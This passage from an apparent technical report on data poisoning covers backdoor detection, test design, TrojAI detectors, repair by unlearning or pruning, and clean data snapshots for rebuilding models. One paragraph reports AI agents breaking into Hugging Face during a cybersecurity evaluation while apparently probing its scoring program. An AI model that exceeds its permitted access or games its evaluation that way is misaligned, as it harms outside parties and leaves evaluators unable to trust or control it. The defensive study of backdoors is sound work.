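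Most models in use should produce a much smaller share of harmful text, so most of the check's alarms would be false, as with the filter in the previous section. If 50 passages in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the check would catch 46 of them and wrongly flag about 540 others. It would therefore work badly as an automatic block, but it could help a team compare a suspect model with a clean one, since both would produce false alarms.

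The check also depends on the graph's quality. When the researchers replaced the graph with UMLS, a database that links medical vocabularies, the check caught 94.5% of harmful passages, but it flagged almost everything else too. UMLS contained so few relationships that the check recognised only about 11% of true claims.

The graph was also built from PubMed articles and abstracts, which are part of The Pile. The researchers class PubMed as hard to poison because experts review its contents, but it still includes some outdated treatments. If a model learned a mistake from PubMed, a graph built from the same articles could contain the same mistake and appear to confirm it.

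The researchers tried three other remedies on poisoned models: an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, relevant PubMed abstracts added to the prompt, and further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. The models had not been instruction-tuned to follow such prompts, so the result is weaker evidence about commercial assistants.

### What a clean test result proves

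A test can miss a failure because the right input never comes up. Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in one input per million. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 random test cases is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The team would need about three million random cases for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. Even then, a single wrong answer would look like any other mistake. An attacker, however, can put the trigger in every input they send.

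If a test produces no failures at all, a simple formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. When the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a team that tests 300 cases without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure in *n* cases raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

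The limit applies only to the kind of case tested. If a classifier reads 3,000 ordinary stop signs correctly, its failure rate on ordinary stop signs is probably below 0.1%, but it could still fail on every stop sign with a yellow sticker. Testing 3,000 signs with yellow stickers would not show how often it fails on signs with blue ones.

Rare conditions need their own test cases for the same reason. If snow at night makes up 0.5% of driving, a random test of 10,000 images will contain about 50 such scenes. If the model gets all 10,000 images right, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.03% for driving in general but about 6% for snow at night.

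Once a team knows the trigger, it needs very few tests to detect a backdoor that usually works. One that works 90% of the time has only a 1% chance of failing twice in a row. At the 1.4% success rate of Hu and colleagues' smallest attack, a team would need about 213 prompts with the trigger, each tried 32 times, for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work. If the trigger is unknown, the team can't try every possible one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion triggers that are only three tokens long.

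#### When clean models also make mistakes

The rule of three is of little use for medical misinformation, because a clean language model also writes some harmful text. The team has to show that the suspect model does so more often, which requires a clean model for comparison.

Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers 20% of the time and a poisoned one does so 25% of the time. The team needs about 860 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. At two minutes per answer, reading all 1,720 would take one person about 57 hours. If the difference is only one percentage point, the team needs about 20,000 answers from each model.

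### Building the sets

A few precautions prevent most of these problems, but the evidence for some is stronger than for others. The medical study directly supports testing the attacked topics separately. Support for splitting data by source or limiting queries comes mainly from arithmetic and from how the attacks work.

#### Collect them independently

The held-out data should come from people and sources that the suspected attacker can't reach. For example, the team could take its own photographs or pay specialists to write questions. A poisoned model's score would then fall, instead of rise, when it repeats the attacker's bad labels.

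For text, Alber and colleagues' classification of The Pile is a useful starting point. They rated each part by whether an outsider could insert misinformation if someone collected it again today. They rated web crawls, GitHub, Stack Exchange and user-written subtitles as vulnerable, and PubMed, court opinions and books published before 1919 as stable. They also rated Wikipedia as stable despite the risk of frontrunning, so a stable rating does not guarantee that a source is safe.

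Independent data can still miss an attack, as the medical benchmarks did.

#### Separate them by source and time

Developers often shuffle a dataset and hold back a random 10%. If a dishonest contractor wrote 500 of 10,000 examples, about 50 of them will end up in the held-out set. The chance that none will is 0.9^500, which is effectively zero. Even if developers hold back only 1% of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents, there is still a 92% chance that at least one will be in the held-out set.

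The team can avoid this by putting everything from any one contractor, website or camera on the same side of the split, using provenance records to tell where each example came from. It should expect lower scores, because the model can no longer benefit from the habits of a particular contributor. The lower scores are usually a better guide to how the model will do with new people and places.

Data collected before an attacker gained access can't contain that attacker's changes, and data created after a model finished training can't have leaked into its training set. A single set rarely has both advantages, so it makes sense to keep an old test set and add a new one regularly. The old set needs a signed record of its date and contents, because an intruder could alter the files without changing their dates.

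#### Remove near-duplicates

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. To find near-duplicates in text, a team can compare overlapping runs of words instead:

similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ runs found in either text

A 100-word email contains 96 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of those runs, so the two versions share 91 of their 101 distinct runs, a similarity of 90%. The team might treat any pair above 80% as duplicates and keep both emails on the same side of the split.

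This method misses translations and paraphrases. It would also miss much of the poison in the medical study, where GPT-3.5 wrote up to 5,000 articles about each attacked topic, because two articles could make the same false claim in different words. A random split would put such articles in both the training and test data, and a model could then score higher by repeating the claim. Grouping documents by topic or claim would help, but someone would have to decide which claims were the same.

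Near-duplicates within the test set also make the results less reliable. If 1,000 test images are slightly different crops of 50 photographs, the team has closer to 50 independent cases than 1,000. After a perfect score, the upper limit on the failure rate could be nearer 6% than 0.3%.

#### Look for leaks into language models

Leaks are especially hard to prevent in language models, because developers train them on public web pages and many benchmarks are public. Exam questions can circulate among students long before anyone puts them in a benchmark. Removing the benchmark's files from the training data would leave those other copies.

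A team that can search the training data should look for near-duplicates of the test questions. If it can't, it can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Rearranging the formula for leaked data gives an estimate of how much the model has memorised:

ℓ = (old score − new score) ÷ (1 − new score)

If a model scores 84% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, the estimate is 20%. This assumes the two sets are equally hard, which the team can check by giving both to people who have seen neither. The sets also have to be large, because chance alone could produce a four-point gap with 500 questions in each set but would seldom do so with 2,000.

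Shuffling the answers to multiple-choice questions is another easy check. A model that has memorised "B" as the answer to a question will do worse when the correct answer moves to "D". Alber and colleagues tested their models on every order of the answers and averaged the results, because language models tend to favour certain positions even without a leak. A model that has memorised the text of the answer will still pass this check.

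#### Seal the test and limit its use

Keeping the answers secret doesn't fully protect a test if people can submit as many attempts as they like. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, someone who knows nothing about the subject can submit 100 sheets of random answers and see how each scores. If they then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, and answer each question by majority vote among the sheets, they will score about 60% on this test. They would still get only about half of any new questions right.

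Honest developers can fool themselves in a similar way, like the user in the first section who tried fifty pairs of thresholds. If 50 models are all really 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 92% on a test of 1,000 cases. Similar models make many of the same mistakes, so the best score is usually closer to 90%.

The owner of a sealed test should therefore limit the number of attempts, log them, and return only an overall score. Rounding that score to a whole percentage hides the effect of changing a single answer, but the random-answer trick still largely works, so the limit on attempts matters more. The owner can also keep a second, unused test for a final decision.

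Sealing a test makes it harder for outside researchers to use. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and MedMCQA both withhold their test answers, so Alber and colleagues used the public validation questions instead. Developers who want to calculate their own scores have the same reason to use the public questions, which leak more easily into training data. An owner can reduce this problem by running a scoring service that outsiders can use.

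The scoring program needs protection too, because someone who knows how it works may find wrong answers that still earn marks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scoring program. Two of the report's writers work at the research organisation METR and one at Redwood Research. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, dated 16 July 2026, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no evidence that anyone had altered the public datasets or models.

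#### Test ordinary, shifted and attacked inputs separately

A single average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a test has 9,000 ordinary cases, 500 from new conditions and 500 attacked ones. A model that gets 95% of the ordinary cases right, 80% of those from new conditions and only 10% of the attacked ones will score 90% overall. If it got 90% of the attacked cases right, its overall score would rise only to 94%. The team should set a pass mark for each group and require every model to meet all of them.

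| Test | What goes into it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary inputs** | A random sample of recent cases from the model's intended use | Backdoors, and harm on rare topics |
| **Shifted inputs** | Genuine cases from new places, seasons, equipment or groups of users | Deliberate attacks |
| **Attacked inputs** | Known triggers, disguised inputs, and topics that an attacker would want to distort | Attacks that nobody thought to include |

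The test of attacked inputs needs the most upkeep because it can quickly go out of date. The filters in Koh and colleagues' study, for example, worked against older attacks but failed against new ones. One way to keep the test current is to ask people who did not build the defence to attack it, then add any attacks that succeed. The team should also include matching clean inputs, such as the same stop sign without the sticker, to see whether the attack or something else in the picture caused the failure.

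A medical team could apply this to vaccines by asking the model open-ended questions about each vaccine it is likely to discuss. Doctors who don't know which model wrote each answer would then compare its answers with those of a clean model. The team wouldn't know which vaccines an attacker had targeted, so it could start with those whose safety people dispute most online, since they are likely targets, and add a random selection of others.

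## How is poisoning found after training, and can the model be repaired?

If a poisoned model passes its tests, its owner may discover the problem only once people are using it. Repairing that model may not be enough, because the same data may have been used to train other models.

### Drift or attack

A model can get worse without an attack because the world changes after training. Engineers call this data drift. According to NSA, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change more likely comes from an attack.

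The rule can fail in both directions. One of NSA's own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every distance at once. An attacker who poisons a system through user feedback could add a few examples a week, so that the damage builds up as slowly as drift.

Backdoors are even harder to detect, because average performance may hardly change. Suppose a content filter handles 100,000 posts a day with 95% accuracy, and an attacker sends 50 posts that contain the trigger. If all 50 get through, measured accuracy falls by about 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the daily figure's typical random variation of about 0.07 points. The backdoor has probably also been there since the model's first day in use, so the owner has no earlier period without it to use for comparison.

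Rerunning an old test can narrow down the cause of a visible decline. If an unchanged model scores as well as before on the test but does worse on live inputs, the inputs have changed. If an updated model does worse on the test than the previous version did, the update probably caused the decline. A backdoor may produce neither pattern. Owners are more likely to learn of one from a user who reports a strange failure, so they should save the input and output of each reported failure and look for features that the failures share.

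### Telling a poisoned model from a clean one

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can still examine the model for a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways of doing this. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the results.

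Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The teams settled on two approaches.

**Weight analysis** checks a model's parameters for unusual patterns without running the model. A team typically trains a detector on models known to be clean or poisoned, then applies it to the suspect one. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), the method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It is fast and works best on small models, because the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out in large ones.

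**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a simple version solves this problem for each label y:

find the smallest change d that makes the model give label y to most inputs x + d

If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor that leads to that label. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it takes far more computing than weight analysis.

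#### How good the detectors were

The evaluators scored each detector by how often it ranked a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 50%. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 100%.

However, that round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering the median score fell by less than five percentage points. But an attacker who can use the trigger many times may be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor, so a perfect score on reliable ones is only limited evidence that a detector would catch such an attack.

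Detectors also performed poorly on models unlike those they were trained on. One team's detector did well on the image classifiers in the programme's third round but poorly on those in the second and fourth. The teams had to do a lot of extra work to move from images to text. The programme did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop weaknesses that look like backdoors. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows also show grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut, so the owner may want to fix it, but finding one doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data.

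The tests also included a much higher share of poisoned models than an owner should normally expect. One test set, described in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, contains 288 classifiers of artificial traffic signs, half of them poisoned. As with the data filters described earlier, false alarms matter much more when poison is rare. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, and a detector caught 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, only about 2% of the models it flagged would be poisoned.

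#### Poison without a trigger

These detectors look for backdoors, so they can miss poisoning that affects ordinary inputs. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, developed a test for models that summarise articles. They make small changes to an article's opening sentences, such as swapping letters or substituting synonyms, and measure how much more often the summary leaves those sentences out:

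sensitivity = (share left out after the changes − share left out before) ÷ share left out before

Clean models averaged 3.0, while poisoned ones averaged between 8.2 and 10.9, so a threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups completely. Summarisation models tend to depend heavily on the start of an article, and poisoning made this tendency stronger. The test relies on that tendency, so a chatbot or image classifier would need a different test.

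### Finding every affected model

Once a team confirms that a dataset is poisoned, every model that used it becomes suspect. Comiter recommends that organisations map in advance which systems share datasets, models and other assets. The NSA also advises tracking the training data behind each model's predecessors, because a model built on a compromised one may inherit its faults.

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on photo collection A and a pedestrian detector on collection B. It later fine-tunes the sign classifier to work at night, and uses the original version to label training pictures for a fourth model. If A turns out to be poisoned, the company has to check the sign classifier, the night version and the fourth model, but not the pedestrian detector. A record of only the datasets each model trained on would miss the fourth model, because it learned from a poisoned model's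 labels and never trained on A.

The company also needs a way to keep working while it investigates. Comiter suggests that a social network whose content filter has failed could rely more on human reviewers.

### Tracing a bad output to its training data

An owner who has recorded a bad output can try to trace it to the training examples that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (2022) introduced an early method. It groups the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters, then tests how well the attack works after the model forgets a group. If the attack works just as well, that group probably didn't contribute to it, and the method sets the group aside. It repeats this on the remaining data until it has narrowed the search to the examples that the attack needs. The method requires the owner to have caught at least one attack in use.

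Influence functions estimate an example's effect without removing it:

influence of example *i* ≈ − g_testᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_i

Here g_i and g_test are the gradients of the loss on the training example and on a chosen test example. They measure how each loss would change if the parameters moved slightly. H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is infeasible for a large language model, so Thota and Nilizadeh approximated it with DataInf. This takes less than an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 400 million parameters.

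Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned nine models on six collections of articles and summaries, with poisoned examples mixed in. The poisoned summaries reversed the article's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact, or introduced a social bias. The researchers ranked the training examples by their influence on 1,000 clean documents and kept the top 20%. They then ran automated checks for signs of each attack, such as a negative summary of a positive article.

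With 10% of the data poisoned, this process reportedly found between 84% and 94% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. Those figures are hard to reconcile with others in the same table. For the sentiment attack on BART-Large, the process reportedly found 93% of the poisoned examples, but only 86% of them were in the shortlist (the top 20%). The numbers would fit if 93% referred only to poisoned examples in the shortlist, in which case the process found about 80% overall.

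The method also worked less well against an attacker who planned for it. When the attacker used a mixture of poisoned examples with high, medium and low influence, the reported share of poisoned examples found fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

### Repairs that change the existing model

A repair has to stop the attack without ruining the model for everyone else. TrojAI combined these two aims in one score:

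fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of clean accuracy kept)

Suppose a repair cuts attack success from 90% to 18%, removing 80% of the attack's success, and clean accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, so the model keeps 90% of its accuracy. Fidelity is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, although the trigger still works almost one time in five. An owner should therefore look at attack success and clean accuracy separately, as well as the combined score.

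#### Fine-tuning on a trusted set

The simplest repair is to continue training the model briefly on a trusted set, then test it again. In the earlier experiments, training on examples that directly opposed a language-switching backdoor largely removed it, but the agent backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues survived three stages of clean training.

One TrojAI team tried a more drastic version called Selective Amnesia. The model first trains on clean examples with random labels, which makes it forget both its normal task and the backdoor. It then relearns the task from a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, which can restore the normal behaviour but contain nothing that would restore the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call the method promising. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, but the trusted set must be clean.

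#### Pruning, blocking and correcting

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to produce the bad behaviour. If the owner has reconstructed the trigger, they can feed it to the model, see which units respond most strongly, and delete them. They need to delete enough units to remove the backdoor without deleting so many that they damage the model.

Another approach leaves the parameters alone and adds a second program that watches the model's internal signals. It can reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger, or correct the signals before they affect the answer. A TrojAI team compared these methods on image classifiers:

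| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy of poisoned models | Clean accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pruning** | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| **Rejecting suspicious inputs** | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| **Correcting internal signals** | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most damage to clean models, which is a reason not to prune every suspect model as a precaution. The team had trained the other two methods on 288 classifiers, including 144 poisoned ones, with examples of inputs that contained triggers, an advantage many owners would lack.

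They also relied on 300 clean reference images. In a separate test of the correction method, replacing five of these with poisoned images raised attack success from 17.8% to 25.7%. Using images from a different setting raised it to 29.0%.

For language models, a simple classifier can learn to recognise the internal signals that accompany a backdoor. In TrojAI's tests, these classifiers had a median score of 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but they averaged 86.5% when the planted text could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately following it. Training such a classifier requires examples with the trigger, so it can help block a known backdoor but won't discover a new one.

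#### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove the effect of chosen examples without full retraining. Researchers first developed it mainly to meet people's requests to delete their personal data. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual direction of training:

w_new = w + α · (gradient of the loss on the suspected examples)

This method adjusts the parameters w to raise the loss on the suspected examples, the reverse of ordinary training, with α setting the size of each step. Too many steps make the model worse at everything, so Thota and Nilizadeh allowed at most 50 and checked the model's quality on 500 clean examples every ten steps. If quality fell below 95% of its original level, they restored the last saved version.

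The method was compared with five alternatives when 10% of the training data was poisoned. "Behaviour removed" measures how often the model stopped showing the planted behaviour. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Behaviour removed | Change in ROUGE-1 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full retraining without the detected examples** | 100% | 0 | 18 |
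| **Gradient ascent** | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 |
| **Retraining in ten separate parts** | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 |
| **Pruning** | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 |
| **Unlearning with another influence method, TracIn** | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 |
| **Training designed to limit each example's effect** | 59.0% | −0.013 | 25 |

Gradient ascent worked better than the other shortcuts but left almost 15% of the planted behaviour in place. Poisoned models also copied more sentences from the article instead of rephrasing them, which the attacker may not have intended, and this unlearning method reversed most of that shift.

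Thota and Nilizadeh claim that their defence is four to six times more efficient than full retraining, but their timings for smaller models don't support this. Finding the examples to unlearn took 14 minutes and unlearning them took another 14, for a total of 28. Full retraining took 18 minutes, or 32 with the search included. The saving could be larger for bigger models. The search took about three hours for these, but each round of unlearning took eight minutes, compared with several hours for retraining.

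*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a generous computing budget. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but they concern summarisation models and planted behaviours without triggers, so they don't show that gradient ascent would remove a hidden backdoor.

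Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Even when a repair reduces the threat, the owner can't be certain the model is clean.

### Repairs that repeat some or all of the training

#### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the owner knows when the poisoned data entered training, such as with last month's user feedback, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with other data. If only the fine-tuning data are poisoned, the owner can go back to the pre-trained model and repeat the fine-tuning with other data, which usually takes much less computation than starting again.

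A checkpoint is less useful when the poison was in a shuffled dataset from the start. If *k* poisoned examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the model will meet the first of them, on average, after this share of the training:

1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

If five poisoned examples are placed randomly in the training data, the first appears, on average, about 17% of the way through the run. With 250, it appears after 0.4%, so going back to a clean checkpoint means repeating almost the whole run. A later checkpoint might have seen too few poisoned examples to have a working backdoor, but no published threshold guarantees this.

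If an intruder replaced the finished model but never touched the data, the owner can fully repair the model by restoring a signed copy from before the break-in, provided that copy was clean.

#### Retraining only the affected shards

Sharded training, usually known as SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), makes it easier to delete data later. Like the voting method described earlier, it trains a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data. If someone finds a bad example, the developer removes it and retrains only that shard's model. Checkpoints saved during training can let the developer repeat only part of that model's run.

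The saving depends on how many shards contain poison. With S shards, each poisoned example has a 1 − 1/S chance of missing a particular one. The chance that all *k* miss it is (1 − 1/S)^*k*, so the average number of shards to retrain is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^*k*)

With ten shards and five poisoned examples, this gives about 4.1 affected shards, so the developer avoids more than half of the retraining. Twenty poisoned examples affect about 8.8 shards, and 250 affect practically all ten. In Thota and Nilizadeh's test, 10% of the data was poisoned, so every shard would almost certainly have contained poisoned examples. That may help explain why sharded training took longer than ordinary retraining.

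More shards would reduce the retraining, but with the same loss of accuracy as in voting. With 501 shards, as in the voting case above, 250 poisoned examples would affect about 197 shards, so the developer would still repeat about 39% of the training.

If each contractor's work goes into a single shard, as suggested for voting, a dishonest contractor affects only that shard, however many examples they poison. The developer has to split the data this way before training.

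#### Retraining on everything

Full retraining starts from new parameters, so it removes whatever the old model learned. But if poisoned examples remain in the data, the new model can learn from them too. If a search finds 800 of 1,000 poisoned examples, 200 remain, and some of the fine-tuning backdoors described earlier needed fewer than 100.

That also raises a question about the perfect score for full retraining in the table above, because Thota and Nilizadeh removed only the examples their method had detected, and it missed some. They describe retraining as an upper limit on recovery. An owner with an incomplete list of bad examples may not remove all of the planted behaviour by retraining.

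The NSA suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, and notes that this works only during training. As explained earlier, adding clean data would probably do little against a simple backdoor.

### Recovery in federated learning

In federated learning, the developer never holds the users' data and so can't delete a poisoned example. But if the developer identifies a malicious user, it may be able to use stored model updates to rebuild the shared model without that user's contributions.

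Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, describe two earlier methods in which a central server keeps the history of the training. To recover, the server starts again without the attacker's updates. The honest updates no longer fit exactly, because each user calculated them for a model that the attacker had influenced. Recovery methods of this kind estimate what the user would have sent instead:

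estimated update = stored update + H · (recovered model − original model)

PDLRecover approximates how a user's updates change as the shared model changes, so the user's device doesn't have to train again in most rounds. Errors in the approximation can build up, so the devices calculate exact updates in the first rounds, at intervals after that, and again at the end. Li and colleagues report that the recovered model was comparable to a fully retrained one and took much less computing to produce.

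Keeping the updates can expose users to membership inference and data reconstruction. A server that stores every update therefore holds the kind of information that federated learning was supposed to keep on people's devices. The history can also be very large. With 10 million parameters, 100 users and 1,000 rounds, it would take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

PDLRecover has no central server, and divides each user's updates among the participants through secret sharing. In a simple version, a user hides the number 7 by picking a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x. One participant receives the point (1, 10) and another receives (2, 13). Either point alone is consistent with any number, but the two together determine the line and reveal the 7. The real scheme can require more participants to combine their shares, and it still works if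 some go offline. It doesn't protect the updates if enough participants collude.

### When to repair and when to rebuild

Repairing the existing model may be enough if the owner knows what the bad behaviour is and can test for it. If 300 tests with a known trigger produce no failures, the attack's success rate is probably below about 1%, by the rule of three. An occasional failure may be acceptable in a tool that drafts summaries for an editor, who can catch a mistake before anyone else reads it.

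A failure rate that is acceptable in some systems can be unacceptable in one that lets an attacker keep trying. After the best repair in the TrojAI comparison, 7% of attacks still succeeded. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. For an agent that can run commands, one success could cause serious harm.

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor remains. The owner may also not know which examples were poisoned or when the attack began. For a high-risk system, it is then safer to rebuild the model from data that the attacker could not have reached. Retraining on the old dataset without the flagged examples takes fewer resources, but it leaves any undetected poison in place.

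## How would a reserve dataset be built and used to rebuild a model?

An owner can rebuild a model from clean data only if someone stored it before the attack. Whoever stores the data has to decide what to copy, how often, and how long to keep it, without knowing when an attack will happen or how long it will go unnoticed.

### Where the idea comes from

It is unclear who first suggested keeping a separate dataset to rebuild AI models after an attack. Several defence and policy documents contain similar ideas.

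In 2019, Comiter wrote that the military should learn to spot compromised AI systems early, so that it can have them "replaced or re-trained immediately". Immediate retraining needs clean data, working code and spare computers, so his advice seems to require some kind of reserve, but he doesn't propose one or say what data the military would use.

Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a similar worry from the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber effects, who said the service had to prepare better for adversaries who corrupt training data.

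The Air Force plans to create a "golden record" of training data, according to Darek Kitlinski, chief technology officer for its manpower and personnel directorate. In GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*, he describes a central repository on which staff from any part of the organisation could run models. The Air Force would protect it separately from other training data and monitor it so that "nobody poisons it or changes things".

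Kitlinski presents the golden record as a way to prevent poisoning, and the article describes no plan to rebuild models from it. The golden record sounds more like a well-guarded working dataset than a reserve. If many teams train on one repository, poisoned data in it could affect all their models, and the Air Force would still need an older copy to rebuild them.

The project's progress is also unclear. Another part of the service, Air Force Materiel Command, has a data plan dated 1 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the command will spend about six months cataloguing its data repositories and AI uses. That catalogue would help someone choose data for a reserve, but the article mentions neither a reserve nor the golden record.

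The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says that operators of AI systems should be able to restore a "known good state". A clean copy of the finished model might be enough, but no clean copy would exist if the model had learned from poisoned data.

### Three kinds of reserve

A **backup copy** is a duplicate of the current working data, and the owner regularly replaces this duplicate with a newer one. **Dated snapshots** are a series of copies that the owner keeps unchanged. An **independent collection** is a set of examples, gathered from other sources or by other people, that the owner has never used to train or tune a model.

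| Threat | Backup copy | Dated snapshots | Independent collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tampering with stored files** | Helps only if the owner notices before replacing the clean copy | Help if one is older than the tampering | Helps if the intruder couldn't reach it |
| **Deletion** | Helps | Help | Helps if it is large and varied enough to train on |
| **Poisoning at source** | Doesn't help if the poison was there when the owner made the copy | Help if one is older than the poison | Helps unless the attacker also influenced the second source |
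| **Theft** | Doesn't help, because the thief has the same data | Don't help much, for the same reason | May help, as the next section discusses |

Suppose a company backs up its labelled road-sign photographs every night. If a disk fails, it loses at most a day's work. But if an intruder changes 300 labels on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, Monday night's backup will already have replaced the last clean copy.

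Snapshots would solve that problem unless the supplier of the photographs had put the attacker's stickers on some of the signs from the beginning. Every snapshot would then contain the same poisoned photographs and still have a valid signature, so the company would need photographs from another source.

The same attack can poison datasets that were collected separately. The US National Academies warn that an adversary can use camouflage, concealment or deception to poison the Air Force's training data despite strong cyber defences. In the earlier radar example, two teams with separate equipment would record the same disguise. Separate web crawls have a similar weakness because they visit many of the same pages.

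Once the owner has trained a model on an independent collection, an attacker can study that model and may learn something about the collection's contents. The owner therefore has to start gathering a new collection after a rebuild.

An owner can combine the three kinds. For example, a company could back up its data every night, keep a snapshot every three months, and pay a separate team to photograph a few thousand signs a year.

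### How many snapshots to keep

Suppose a team takes a snapshot on the first day of January, April, July and October. An attacker poisons the data on 15 February 2025, and the team discovers this 14 months later, on 15 April 2026. The newest clean snapshot is from 1 January 2025, which makes it about 15 and a half months old. The five snapshots taken since then all contain the poison, so the team has a clean one only if it kept at least the last six.

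With this schedule, the newest clean copy is always between 14 and 17 months old. It is 14 months old if the poison arrived just after a snapshot, and nearly 17 if it arrived just before the next one. If *L* is the time between poisoning and discovery, and *I* is the interval between snapshots, then

age of the newest clean copy = between *L* and *L* + *I*

snapshots to keep = *L*/*I*, rounded up, + 1

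For a delay of 14 months, this gives:

| Interval | Age of the newest clean copy | Snapshots to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Monthly** | 14 to 15 months | Up to 15 |
| **Quarterly** | 14 to 17 months | Up to 6 |
| **Yearly** | 14 to 26 months | Up to 3 |

Monthly snapshots would save the team at most two more months of data than quarterly ones, but the team would have to keep more than twice as many. The team loses most of the data because it discovers the poison late, so finding the poison six months sooner would help more than taking snapshots more often.

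The 14 months is only an example, and real delays could be longer. Hershkovitz warns of dormant poisoning, in which the planted behaviour doesn't appear until a crisis or a particular trigger. Six quarterly snapshots guarantee a clean copy only if someone finds the poison within 15 months. A team can extend that period cheaply by also keeping one snapshot from each year for five years. If it discovers poison after 30 months, the newest clean copy will be between 30 and 42 months old, which may still be better than having none.

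#### Storing only the changes

Six full copies of a 10-terabyte dataset take up 60 terabytes. If only half a terabyte changes each quarter, the team can store one full copy and five sets of changes, for a total of 12.5 terabytes. But each later version depends on the full copy and on every set of changes before it. Damage to the full copy would ruin all six versions, so the team should keep a second full copy elsewhere.

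#### Finding out when the poison arrived

To choose a snapshot, the team needs to know when the attack began. Under the UK government code, developers are to record at least the source of public training data and when they obtained it, so that they can check whether a reported attack affected them. If the team learns that an attacker bought a domain in March, it can look up when it first downloaded anything from that domain after the purchase.

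If the team has no such records but knows the trigger, it can train a model on one of the middle snapshots and test for the backdoor. It then tries an older snapshot if the backdoor appears, or a newer one if it doesn't. With six snapshots, three training runs are enough to find where the backdoor begins, as long as the poison stayed in the data once it arrived. A snapshot that passes the test could still contain some poison, but too little to produce a working backdoor, so it would be prudent to go back one snapshot further.

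Snapshots also narrow the search for poisoned items. Suppose the working dataset has 1,000,000 items, of which 800,000 are unchanged since the last clean snapshot. Any poisoned items must be among the other 200,000. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean items would then produce about 2,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If the search goes well, the team can return some of the newer data to the training set.

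### What dates can guarantee

Snapshots rely on the fact that an attacker can't put poison into a copy that already exists. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, turned this into a formal guarantee. They describe an attack by two lengths of time:

earliness = end of data collection − date of the first poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the last poisoned example − date of the first + 1

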